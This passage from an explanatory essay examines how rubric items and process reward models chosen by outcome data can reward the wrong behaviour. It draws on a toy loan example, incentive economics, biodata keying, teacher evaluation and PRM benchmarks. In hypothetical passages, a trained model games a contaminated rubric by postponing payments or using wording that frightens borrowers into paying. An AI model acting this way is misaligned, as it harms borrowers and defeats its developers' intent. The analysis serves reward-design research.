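- B = 0.5Q + 0.7H + noise (the review proposes payments the borrower can easily meet in the first year)
- C = 0.8D + noise (the review asks whether the loan is good for the borrower)

The noise terms are independent of each other and of everything else, and their sizes give Y and each item a variance of 1. To find the correlation between an item and Y, multiply their weights on each shared ingredient and add up the results:

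- A with Y: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- B with Y: (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.72
- C with Y: 0

A correlation of 0.48 is respectable. In the National Research Council's illustration of a 0.40 correlation, which uses 400 imaginary workers, 98% of the high scorers do at least adequate work, compared with 53% of the low scorers. But validation picks B and drops C, and more data would only make the bank more certain of that choice. With ten thousand old reviews, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.01 or less, and the gap between A and B is 0.24.

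If the bank followed each loan to the end, postponing payments would no longer help. This would remove the contamination, giving Y = 0.6Q + noise, again with a variance of 1. A would still correlate 0.48 with the outcome, while B would fall to 0.30, so the better item would now have the higher correlation. C would stay at zero, because removing contamination doesn't add what the measure leaves out.

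A little contamination is enough to reverse the order of A and B. If H has weight h in the outcome, B's correlation is 0.30 + 0.7h, which exceeds A's 0.48 once h passes about 0.26, less than half the weight of Q. Below that point, validation picks the right item of the two, so a developer with a clean enough outcome has less to fear. If none of the candidates reflected H, it would behave like extra noise, so the pool of candidates matters as much as the outcome.

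Random noise does much less harm. Gottfredson notes that, given enough data, an employer will choose the same set of tests with an unreliable criterion measure as with a reliable one, provided both measure the same kind of performance. If extra noise doubled the variance of Y, the correlations of A and B with Y would shrink to 0.34 and 0.51, but their order would not change.

In the model, B is the counterpart of the item that agrees too well with age. A perfect measure of Q would correlate only 0.6 with Y, because the rest of Y comes from H and noise. B correlates 0.72 with Y, which is more than sound reasoning alone could produce and should make the bank suspicious. But a real bank doesn't know that limit. It could get some idea by checking whether good scores on B also go with fewer defaults in the third year.

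Suppose the bank's ultimate criterion counts both kinds of soundness equally, as Q + D. A and C each correlate 0.57 with that sum and B correlates 0.35, so validation has picked the worst of the three items and dropped one of the two best. D can even lower the outcome Y, because honest dealing sometimes loses a sale and care for the borrower may sometimes lose a repayment. If D had a weight of −0.1 in Y, C's correlation with Y would be −0.08. Ten thousand reviews are enough to detect that, and a method that fits weights to the data would then penalise asking whether the loan is good for the borrower.

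### What happens when the chosen item becomes the reward

While the bank is choosing rubric items, the rubric is the test and repayment is the criterion measure. Once training starts, the rubric becomes the measure of success, and training changes the model's behaviour to raise its score.

Gottfredson describes the same switch in workplaces. An organisation may develop supervisor ratings for research, when nobody has much reason to care about the scores, and later use them to decide pay and promotion. Workers and supervisors then have a reason to game the ratings. Gottfredson cites Bartlett's finding that when an organisation used the same performance measure for both research and appraisal, the two sets of scores were sometimes uncorrelated. The 0.72 for item B has the same weakness, because it comes from reviews written when nobody was rewarded for satisfying B.

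Suppose training can improve Q and H by amounts whose squares add up to 1. B rises most when Q and H improve in proportion to their weights in B, 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing these weights by √(0.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.86 gives improvements of 0.58 in Q and 0.81 in H. Repayment then rises by 0.6 × (0.58 + 0.81), or about 0.84. If the model had trained on A, Q alone would have risen, by 1, and repayment would have risen by only 0.6.

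The worse item therefore looks confirmed, because the bank validated B, trained on it, and repayments improved more than they would have with A. Testing on fresh loans would not reveal the mistake, since H raises first-year repayment on those too. The same caution applies to the Kaggle agent whose rubric held up on 54 new competitions. New competitions guard against items that looked good by chance, but they share any fault built into the leaderboard.

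Economists reached a similar result by studying pay. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than what the employer wants, it will not in general produce ideal incentives, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Gibbons sets out a later version of the model in which a worker can take two actions, a₁ and a₂. The employer wants y but can pay only for p:

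- y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise
- p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The worker's effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂², and each unit of p earns a bonus b. The worker does best by choosing a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, which puts effort into each action in proportion to its weight in the performance measure. This is the rule that the model followed when it trained on B. The best bonus for the employer and worker together is

b* = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

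where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists of weights, treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. If the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and paying for p is useless.

For a bank that wants Q, the arrow f is (1, 0), and item A points in the same direction. For item B, cos θ is 0.58, which equals the rise in Q. The most value the employer and worker can create in this model is proportional to cos² θ, so even with the best bonus, paying for B creates about a third as much value as paying for A. If the bank instead treated Y, its measure of Q, as the goal, the cosine would rise to 0.99 for B and fall to 0.71 for A, so B would be better aligned with the goal than A.

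Gibbons credits Baker with correcting the belief that a good performance measure is one that correlates highly with the goal. A measure is good if rewarding it leads people to do valuable things. A division's earnings and its company's share price might move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager paid on earnings could neglect the long run. In the bank example, the equivalent would be an item such as "the review describes the local economy as growing", because rewarding a model for writing that sentence does not make the economy grow. An item that tracked all the noise in Y, and nothing else, would correlate 0.53 with repayment, which is higher than item A's correlation.

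Sears had a similar problem in its car-repair shops, where it paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Good mechanics may well have earned more than bad ones under the scheme, but it also paid mechanics for inventing faults.

Keeping several items in the bank is better than keeping only the winning one. The table shows what one unit of effort achieves under different rewards, with rubric items weighted equally.

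| Reward | Correlation with Y | Rise in Q | Rise in H | Rise in D | Rise in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.84 |
| A + B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A + B + C | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Y itself | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.85 |

B alone and A + B agree with repayment almost equally well (0.720 and 0.717), but training on A + B raises Q 1.5 times as much as training on B alone. Someone looking only at the correlations would have no reason to prefer A + B.

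Adding C is harder to justify to anyone who looks only at repayment, because it lowers the rubric's correlation with Y and the gain in Y. But it is the only change in the table that improves D. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show that when a company can measure one of its goals less well than another, its best manager may be biased towards the badly measured goal. A loan officer who insists on C despite its zero correlation could be useful to the bank in the same way. Dropping C could also do active damage. Gibbons assumes that doing more of one action does not make the other harder, and admits that this leaves out cases where actions compete for attention. If the model has one page for its reasons, every sentence about easy first-year payments leaves less space for the borrower's interests.

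### Choosing by an outcome and training on it

Training on repayment (Y) directly would raise Q by 0.71, compared with 0.58 for training on B, the item validated against it. B does worse because it gives H more weight than Q, while Y weights them equally. In this case, then, outcome validation is not just a weaker form of outcome supervision with a smaller share of the same faults.

The comparison makes direct training look better than it is, because the model has only one kind of H. A real outcome has many, and training on it can find ones that nobody has thought of. Choosing a rubric is more limited because the choice can carry only so much information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers are enough to single out one rubric from 1,024 (2¹⁰), so the bank's choice among that many rubrics can carry at most 10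 bits of information about the repayments it consulted, however many there were. Choosing 12 items from 40 allows about 5.6 billion sets, so the bank's choice carries at most about 32 bits.

A model trained on 100,000 loans, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each, can receive up to 100,000 bits of information. If nine in ten borrowers repay, the rewards are more predictable and the limit falls to about 47,000 bits, well over a thousand times what the choice of 12 items can carry. From that much information, the model could learn that first-year payments hold up when it steers struggling borrowers towards a second lender, or that a certain wording frightens people into paying from their savings. It can't learn such a detailed trick from a choice among 1,024 rubrics unless one of them already rewards it.

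A few bits can still do a lot of harm, because the number of bits doesn't measure how much depends on them. Choosing B over A takes one bit, but the bank may then score 100,000 reviews on B. Those scores add no new information about repayment, yet they all push the model in the direction that one bit selected. The rubric also doesn't have to contain the whole trick. Item B doesn't mention postponing payments until month thirteen, but a capable model rewarded for easy first-year payments can find that tactic on its own.

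Ten bits also allow quite strong selection. Suppose each rubric's agreement with repayment is the sum of a sound part and a contaminated part, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Of 1,024 rubrics, the one with the highest agreement will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The two parts contribute equally to that, so the rubric the bank selects will on average be both unusually sound and unusually contaminated, with each part about 2.3 standard deviations above its own mean.

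MacDermott's argument for holding a test back until the end does not remove this worry. In MacDermott's example, the test passed aligned models nine times as often as the others. Holding a measure back keeps the model from learning to exploit it, but does not correct a measure that ranks the wrong candidates higher to begin with. The bank used repayment only once, to compare A and B, and still picked the worse item.

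The small number of bits does let people inspect the result of the choice. Nobody at the bank can read 100,000 reviews to see what a model learned from repayments, but a loan officer can read twelve items in a few minutes and ask, for each one, how a borrower could satisfy the first-year record without being a good risk. For item B, an experienced officer would probably think of the payment holiday.

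## What happened when employers and schools tied standards to results

For about a century, employers have kept questions for job applicants because the answers agree with results. Farmer (2006), in *A Brief Review of Biodata History, Research, and Applications*, traces the idea to 1894, when someone at a meeting of the Chicago Underwriters proposed asking every would-be life insurance agent the same questions about marital status, addresses, money and earlier jobs. By the 1920s, researchers were comparing the answers of good and poor performers and giving weight to the answers that separated them. A 1935 review cited more than twenty ways of working out the weights. According to Farmer, researchers in the field thought for decades that it didn't really matter why the questions worked.

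### Questions that good workers answered differently

Psychologists call these questionnaires biodata and the scoring method empirical keying. The employer gives a long questionnaire to workers whose performance it already knows. In one version, it correlates each question with performance and keeps the questions whose correlation is large enough. In another, it compares how often the best third and the worst third of the workers chose each answer. An answer adds a point if the best workers chose it more often, subtracts a point if the worst workers did, and counts for nothing if both groups chose it about equally often. For example, if 40% of the best workers and 30% of the worst say they prefer moderate supervision, that answer adds a point. An applicant's score is the sum of these points.

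The bank did the same with loan reviews when it kept the twelve rubric items that tracked repayment.

Empirical keying is very good at finding patterns, including those that arise by chance. If 100 workers answer 200 questions unrelated to performance, the correlation between each question and performance will have a standard error of about 1/√99, or 0.10. The largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these questions will show a correlation of about 0.27.

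Adding several such questions together makes things worse. The best twelve of the 200 will have an average correlation, r, of a little under 0.20. In the same 100 workers, a score that adds up those twelve answers will correlate with performance at about

12r / √[(12r)² + 12(1 − r²)] ≈ 0.57

If a scoring key fits only chance patterns in the 100 workers used to build it, its correlation with results will drop to about zero in the next 100. Psychologists call this kind of drop shrinkage, and check for it by applying the finished key to people whose data weren't used to build it. Gabbard (1988), in *Development of a Weighted Application Blank for the Carryout Clerk Classification*, built a key to predict staff turnover at a large retailer. Its correlation with turnover fell from 0.28 in the first group of clerks to 0.19 in the second, where it was no longer statistically significant.

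Chance is less of a problem for the bank, because with ten thousand reviews the best twelve of forty useless items would together reach a correlation of only about 0.04. A developer who chooses rubric items using seventy examples is in a situation much closer to that of the employer with 100 workers, and needs fresh examples to find out which items did well only by chance.

### Starting from a theory of the job

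A psychologist can also start from a theory of what the job requires, such as persistence, and write or pick questions that should show whether an applicant has it. Russell and Kuhnert (1992), in *New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems*, traced complaints that biodata research was "atheoretical empiricism" back to the 1950s and expected them to continue until researchers could explain how theory, questions and performance were connected.

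Reiter-Palmon and Connelly (2000), in *Item Selection Counts*, compared the two approaches directly. They used the answers that 1,969 first-year university students had given to 389 questions about school, family, friends and hobbies. They built their keys on two thirds of the students and tested them on the rest. One thing they tried to predict was the students' grade average at university, measured four years after the questionnaire. Three psychologists chose 71 questions that they thought reflected relevant qualities, such as work ethic and verbal skill, and grouped them into seven scales. (Even these scales were not free of outcomes, because a regression on grades set the weight of each one.)

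Keying worked best when the psychologists had chosen the questions first. Keys built from their 71 questions predicted university grades better than the seven scales did, by about 0.10, and the advantage held among new students. Keys built from 71 random questions did much worse. With the correlation method, their correlation with grades among new students was 0.32 lower than that of the keys built from the psychologists' questions.

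The method that compares the best and worst thirds made the random questions look much better than they were. Among the students used to build the keys, the random questions came within 0.08 of the chosen ones, but among new students the gap was 0.22. This is probably partly because the method counted any answer if the two groups' rates of choosing it differed by at least five percentage points. With about 440 students in each group, a useless answer that half the students choose would pass about 14% of the time. The correlation method required a correlation of at least 0.10, which a useless question would reach about 0.03% of the time.

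A larger pool of questions did not reliably make up for the lack of theory. For university grades and for leadership at school, keys built from the psychologists' questions did as well as keys drawn from all 389 questions, or slightly better. For school grades, keys drawn from all 389 worked best. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly also examined one of the keys built without a theory and could not explain why many of its questions were connected with grades.

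This is fairly good news for the bank, whose loan officers wrote the forty candidates before anyone looked at repayments. It is less reassuring about methods that have a language model write the candidates and then select among them by results, because nobody has had to defend the model's suggestions, even though they are much better than random.

*Meta-Analysis of Biodata in Employment Settings* (Speer, Tenbrink and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 180 separate samples. Overall scores built by keying had an estimated correlation of 0.44 with work outcomes, compared with 0.24 for scores built from theory. But the two methods did about equally well when Speer and colleagues compared biodata scores with ratings of the particular kind of performance those scores should predict in theory. Much of keying's advantage may therefore come from fitting the score to whatever measure of success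 the employer uses.

*Applying theory to the black box*, an earlier defence of keying, supports that interpretation. It reports two field studies in which a keyed score's correlations with other tests varied with the criterion used to build the key and how closely the new setting resembled the old one. What a keyed questionnaire measures therefore depends partly on the criterion the employer keyed it to.

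### Forty-one questions in 79 organisations

Keyed questionnaires had a reputation for working only in the organisation that built them and for becoming less accurate after a few years. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, blamed the way employers usually built them. They started with 128 questions for first-line supervisors, each with a psychological rationale. In the first round, they kept a question only if the answers correlated with performance in at least four of six overlapping analyses and somebody could explain the correlation in terms of the job. They repeated the work on new groups of employers, eventually covering more than 10,000 supervisors in 39 organisations. The final key contained the 41 questions that held up in all five groups.

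Rothstein and colleagues then tested the key, without changing it, on about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organisations, some of them 11 years after the work began. Scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with ratings of the supervisors' ability and 0.27 with ratings of how well they did their duties. After correcting for measurement error, the researchers estimated that the correlation with ability would be at least 0.26 in nine out of ten organisations. They also tested whether the scores merely reflected how long people had been supervisors. Among supervisors with the same number of years' experience, the average correlation with ability ratings was still 0.28.

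This is a very careful way to choose standards by results. A developer could use the same rule for a rubric, keeping an item only if a person can explain why it should matter and it agrees with results in several separate settings. The bank has met only the first condition, because all its evidence comes from one setting, the bank itself.

The measure of success, however, was the average of two ratings, one of them from the person's own boss. One published sample question asks how much recognition the person usually gets for their accomplishments, with answers ranging from "none at all" to "sometimes more than deserved". A boss who likes an employee may well praise them more and rate them higher, regardless of how well the employee does the job. If so, answers to that question would correlate with the ratings in all 79 organisations, and testing it in another 79 wouldn't expose the problem.

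A smaller study suggests that this is more than a theoretical worry. *Dimensions of biodata items and their relationships to item validity* describes a 160-item questionnaire completed by 528 clerical workers, with a scoring key built on supervisors' ratings. The questions that agreed best with the ratings tended to be the seven about other people's opinions of the worker, five of which asked how the worker's own supervisor would judge the worker's personality. These may be good questions if supervisors know their staff well, but they also come close to asking workers to predict their own ratings. A rubric has the same weakness if one language model scores the items and the same model, or a similar one, decides which answers count as successes.

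The people in Rothstein and colleagues' study already had their jobs. Applicants have a reason to give the answers that score well, and Reiter-Palmon and Connelly warn that questions with an obvious connection to the job may be easier to fake. Even so, an applicant usually sees the questionnaire once and has to guess the key. A model may never see the rubric either, but it is trained on scores for many thousands of its answers. The 0.30 in new organisations is therefore good evidence about a questionnaire that people fill in once, but not about a rubric that a model trains on.

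### When supervisors and sales figures disagree

Employers who distrust sales figures often ask for a supervisor's opinion instead. Two meta-analyses compared supervisors' ratings with results such as sales or output. Heneman (1986) covered 23 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 after correcting for measurement error. Bommer, Johnson and colleagues (1995) found a correlation of 0.39 in a larger analysis, which means ratings and results shared only about 15% of their variation (0.39 squared). Some of that agreement may arise because supervisors often know the figures when they write the ratings.

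Supervisors' ratings may differ from sales figures because supervisors are poor judges who reward people they like, or because sales figures leave out much of the job and partly reflect the salesperson's territory. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because it is the same whichever measure is treated as the standard. Gottfredson warns that even measures designed to capture the same performance usually capture somewhat different parts of it, some of them unwanted. Choosing between measures is therefore partly a decision about which kinds of performance the organisation values.

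Bommer and colleagues found that ratings and objective measures agreed considerably more closely when both covered the same aspect of the work, such as how much a person produced. We should expect this if much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. If supervisors were simply bad at judging, matching what the two measures cover should help less.

Two measures can also both be informative but hardly agree. Russell and Kuhnert describe a study of retail store managers who went through an assessment centre, a series of simulated tasks scored by trained observers. The overall score correlated 0.28 with their superiors' ratings and 0.32 with their stores' net profit. Managers who scored three or more made on average $1,200 more profit in the first quarter of 1989 than those who scored two or less. If the assessment score captured everything that ratings and profit had in common,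 their correlation would be only 0.28 × 0.32, or about 0.09. An employer who judged the ratings by profit might well have dropped them.

The bank could make the same mistake with a rubric item. A low correlation with repayment is a reason to ask what the item measures. It may measure something that repayment misses, or nothing at all. A developer who wants to keep the item because it measures something different needs evidence, such as closer agreement with a measure of that thing.

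Assessment centres also show that a total score can predict success even when it is unclear what its parts measure. Observers rate each candidate on several qualities, such as judgment and leadership, in each of several exercises. If the ratings measured those qualities, a candidate's judgment ratings should be similar across exercises and less similar to their leadership ratings. Russell and Kuhnert report that most studies found only limited evidence of either pattern, although the overall scores predicted performance quite well. Similarly, a rubric's total could track correct answers even if the item labelled "checks its assumptions" mostly reflected the judge's general impression of the answer. Validating the total would not reveal this problem, which would matter once a developer started rewarding the item.

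### Classroom observation and test scores

Schools provide a closer match to process supervision than biodata does, because classroom observers score the work as it is done. The Gates Foundation funded the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which studied about 3,000 volunteer teachers in six American school districts between 2009 and 2012. Observers scored videos of lessons using written rubrics, with items such as how the teacher uses questions and discussion. The researchers compared these scores with the teacher's value added, which is how much pupils' test scores rose after adjusting for their earlier scores and background. Pupils also filled in surveys about their teachers.

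In *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), Kane and Staiger analysed 7,491 videos from 1,333 teachers, scored on five rubrics. Scores on all five had modest positive correlations with value added, roughly between 0.1 and 0.3. As with supervisors and sales, the modest correlations could mean that the rubrics were poor, that the tests missed much of good teaching, or both.

The project then had to decide how to weight observations, surveys and test gains in a single score for each teacher. When the researchers chose the weights that best predicted later gains on the state test, observation received almost no weight. For middle school English, the best weights were 81% for past test gains, 17% for pupil surveys and 2% for classroom observation.

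Observation added little to predictions of state test gains because past gains on the same test, which share that test's faults, were the closest available measure. That does not mean observation was nearly worthless. In the project's own comparison, a composite weighted to predict state test gains correlated 0.69 with those gains, while an equally weighted composite correlated 0.53. On a different test that asked for more demanding thinking, the equally weighted composite did better, at 0.33 compared with 0.29. It was also more reliable, at 0.76 compared with 0.51. The project recommended that test gains count for between a third and a half.

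A bank could easily repeat the first step. If it combined a rubric with a direct prediction of repayment in one score, and used repayment data to set the weights, the rubric might get 2% of the weight. The bank would learn very little from that about the quality of the reasoning.

Value-added scores can mislead because some teachers get easier classes. To address this, the project randomly assigned classes among participating teachers in the same school, grade and subject for the 2010–11 school year. Kane, McCaffrey, Miller and Staiger reported in 2013 that teachers whom the earlier measures had identified as more effective produced larger gains on average, by about the amount predicted. This is evidence that teachers caused some of the difference. But the prediction combined observation with surveys and past test gains, so its success doesn't show that the observers' items identified good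 teaching on their own.

Jesse Rothstein and William Mathis, who reviewed the project for the National Education Policy Center, thought that even this went too far. Many pupils did not stay with their assigned teachers, and other pupils and teachers did not take part at all, which in the reviewers' view prevented firm conclusions. They also rejected the case for roughly equal weights, because they thought the three measures captured distinct parts of teaching. Somebody therefore had to judge which parts were most important, and the project's data could do little to settle that. This second criticism is convincing only to those who accept that tests leave something out, but the reversal on the more demanding test is good evidence that tests do.

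Using the project's data, Steinberg and Garrett (2016) found that teachers got better observation scores when their pupils arrived with higher achievement, even after accounting for the teachers' ability. The effect was stronger in English than in maths, and stronger for the parts of the rubric that depend on how teacher and pupils interact. For example, it is easier to lead a lively discussion in a class that has done the reading. Observation scores therefore still depend partly on which pupils a teacher happens to get. If test gains are also imperfectly adjusted for the pupils' starting point, the same luck can make the rubric and the outcome agree.

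For AI rubrics, an easy problem is the equivalent of an able class, because the reasoning looks tidy and the answer is usually right. Developers can correct for this much better than schools can, by having a model attempt the same problem many times and checking whether a rubric item separates the good attempts from the bad ones, as some of the methods described earlier do. They can also assign problems at random, without the class changes that can disrupt random assignment in schools.

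The teachers' scores did not affect their pay or jobs, so the project measured rubrics without the pressure to score well that training always puts on a model. When a school attaches consequences to observation, a teacher can change a few habits over a term, and an observer sees only a handful of lessons. A training run can change a model's behaviour within hours and reward it on every attempt. The classroom correlations are therefore best compared with a rubric's agreement with results before training begins, and a developer would have to measure that agreement again as the model changes.

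## Step-scoring models labelled and tested by final answers

In mathematics, a program can check a final answer at once, and a person can usually say whether each step is right. Researchers can therefore train one model on final answers and another on direct judgments of the steps, then compare how well the two tell good reasoning from bad. Employers and schools could only approximate this comparison. Which model does better has depended on how researchers test them.

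### Wrong steps in school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates on grade-school word problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems a model gets wrong. The trace error is the share of its correct answers that it reached with at least one wrong step. In one of their examples, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but in one of its steps it wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

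They trained one model by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and another to imitate solutions written by people. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed, but the model trained on final answers has the higher rate whether an error counts only when both raters saw it (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%).

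Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to score solutions step by step. For one model, they labelled every step in a solution right or wrong according to whether the final answer was right. This model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They found a similar pattern in final steps alone, where the result is already settled.

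This is some of the best evidence in favour of learning standards from results. Like Cronbach and Meehl's thermometer, the reward model started from a crude standard and ended up closer to what people cared about. When Uesato and colleagues rewarded a model using the reward model's scores instead of final answers directly, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, and its final-answer error also fell.

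But the human labels were not independent of the answers. Raters saw a reference solution beside the model's solution and marked the first major mistake. The instructions defined this as a step containing incorrect information, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The second criterion is close to what a Monte Carlo label estimates. The reward model trained on human labels also began as a copy of the outcome-trained one, because the researchers had only 1,560 labelled solutions. Comparing the two reward models therefore probably understates how much the kind of label matters.

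Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, manipulating users may well raise the satisfaction they report.

### Human labels, tested by final answers

Lightman and colleagues collected far more human judgments, about 800,000 step labels on solutions to competition problems, and released them as the PRM800K dataset. Their labellers could also see the correct answer, which appears after the question in a screenshot of the labelling page.

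The final answer also influenced which solutions people labelled. Lightman and colleagues favoured "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current reward model rated highly but which reached a wrong final answer. This was a sensible use of expensive labelling time, because every such solution contains a mistake that the reward model missed. But this selection also made labellers less likely to see a wrong step followed by a right answer.

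OpenAI tested the finished reward models with best-of-N, in which each model ranks N solutions to a problem and the final answer of its top-ranked solution is checked. The process-supervised reward model's top-ranked solutions had the correct final answer on 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. OpenAI reported that this model's lead over the outcome-supervised one widened as N grew, and described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

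Best-of-N is a natural test for a developer who wants right answers, and it takes little work because nobody has to read the solutions. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a reward model gave a solution the highest score because of its reasoning.

### Two tests with opposite winners

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran into this problem while building reward models for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. They trained three reward models from the same seven-billion-parameter starting point, each on a different kind of label. The first used Monte Carlo labels, with eight completions per step. The second used a larger language model's judgements of each step in the same solutions. The third used the human labels in PRM800K.

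They tested each model in two ways. The first was best-of-8, averaged over seven sets of problems. The second was ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A reward model has to find that step or report that the solution is sound. If a is the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it clears, its score is

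F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This is low if either share is low, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 (% correct) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Their best-of-8 scores differ slightly, and all three are below the 66.2 scored by taking the most common of the eight answers. On ProcessBench, the top and bottom models are more than 16 points apart.

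The gap was widest on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, the Monte Carlo model found the first wrong step in 12.1% of faulty solutions and accepted 54.4% of sound ones, compared with 29.8% and 86.3% for the model trained on human labels. But on grade-school problems the Monte Carlo model was the best of the three, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. This is consistent with what Uesato and colleagues found on the same kind of problem.

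The human labels came from a different and smaller set of solutions, so differences in the solutions could partly explain their advantage. The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the judging model's labels is cleaner because both used the same 860,000 solutions. Switching from Monte Carlo labels to the judge's lowered the best-of-8 score by 0.6 points and raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points.

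The choice of test can decide the winner. Suppose a model writes two five-step solutions to a problem. Solution 1 has a wrong third step but still ends with the right answer. Solution 2 is sound until an error in its last step produces a wrong answer. A reward model that judges steps well might give 0.9 to each sound step and 0.1 to each wrong one. Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores, so each solution gets 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07, and the choice between them is random.

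A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels might give the incorrect third step a score of 0.8, because solutions often reach the correct answer after steps like it. Solution 1 then scores 0.52 and Solution 2 still scores 0.07. This reward model always picks Solution 1 and so gets the point on best-of-N, but it fails on ProcessBench because it misses the error in the third step.

Zhang and colleagues hand-checked a sample of solutions with right answers and found that a substantial share contained wrong steps, as the first solution does. The share was higher for harder problems.

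They argue that a Monte Carlo label is a forecast of success and gives little direct information about whether the current step is correct. Another of their results supports this. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, ranking solutions by the last step's score alone worked better than multiplying all the scores, while multiplying worked better for models trained on human labels or a judge's verdicts. If every score forecasts the same final result, the last one already includes the information in the earlier ones, whereas if each score is a verdict on a different step, the earlier scores still add information.

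### Errors that a right answer hides

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which are the hardest cases for a standard learned from results. Zhang and colleagues average each reward model's results over four sets of problems, but one set has only seven such cases and another has 259. If every case counts equally instead, two models trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found the wrong step in 4% and 14% of cases. A model built with Yuan and colleagues' method, which gets step scores from labels on whole solutions, found it in 21%.

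The model trained on human labels did much better, but still found only 33%. Lightman and colleagues preferred to label solutions with wrong answers, which left the model with fewer examples of this kind of error and may partly explain why it missed so many.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each reward model gave its lowest score, because one very low score largely determines the product of the step scores. In four publicly released models (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually contains the answer, so these models were to a large extent ranking solutions by their answers. Zhang and colleagues blame this on developers improving process reward models until they do well on best-of-N.

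A reward model could also come to put its lowest score on the final step without anyone tuning it on best-of-N. Some solutions do go wrong at the end, and a good reward model should give those their lowest score there. Monte Carlo labels are also most accurate on the last step, where nothing is left to complete and the label is simply whether the answer is right, so a model could learn to give its most confident scores there. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues eventually released put their lowest score on the final step much less often on the same responses, so the pattern is avoidable.

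A process reward model doesn't necessarily judge steps better than an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model score each solution one step at a time, and it reached an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a process reward model about a tenth of the size, reached 31.5.

### Outcomes as one of two witnesses

Zhang and colleagues continued to use outcomes, but combined them with the judging model's labels. Of the 860,000 solutions, they kept only the 40% or so where the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model agreed on the location of the first error. A reward model trained on these solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. On best-of-8, the three models scored about the same.

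Agreement helps if the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose Monte Carlo labels are correct for 65% of steps, a judge is correct for 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 59% of steps, and 88% of the labels they agree on will be correct. Agreement helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes, which could well be the case here because the models that wrote, completed and judged the solutions all belonged to the Qwen family.

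The filtered data did as well as the judge's labels, but no better. This shows that outcomes can help a developer get the same quality from less data, though a random 40% of the judge's labels might have done as well. At a larger scale, filtering three million examples down to 1.5 million produced a seven-billion-parameter reward model with an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on the much smaller set of human labels. Using the reward model to choose among eight answers scored 67.6, compared with 66.2 for taking the most common answer. The model also found the wrong step in 56% of the 521 cases where the final answer was right.

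Monte Carlo labels worked best when Zhang and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if all eight completions failed. Requiring more successes before calling a step right made the reward model worse on both tests. Repeated failure seems to be fairly good evidence against a step, while a few failures may only mean the rest of the problem is hard.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of Monte Carlo labels by comparing them with the human labels in part of PRM800K, using seven models to complete the solutions. The Monte Carlo labels were right between 61% and 66.5% of the time. *Math-Shepherd* had reported 86%, but on grade-school problems. Larger completers gave no clear improvement. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters produced labels that were 63.1% accurate, while a mathematics model with 1.5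 billion reached 66.5%. One reason may be that stronger completers also recover from more bad steps.

Xie and colleagues addressed the recoveries by having a judging model check whether each successful completion reached the answer by correcting the step in question. If it did, the completion counted as a failure for that step. In one problem about the prime factors of 10,101, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, while one trained on the corrected labels gave it 42.6.

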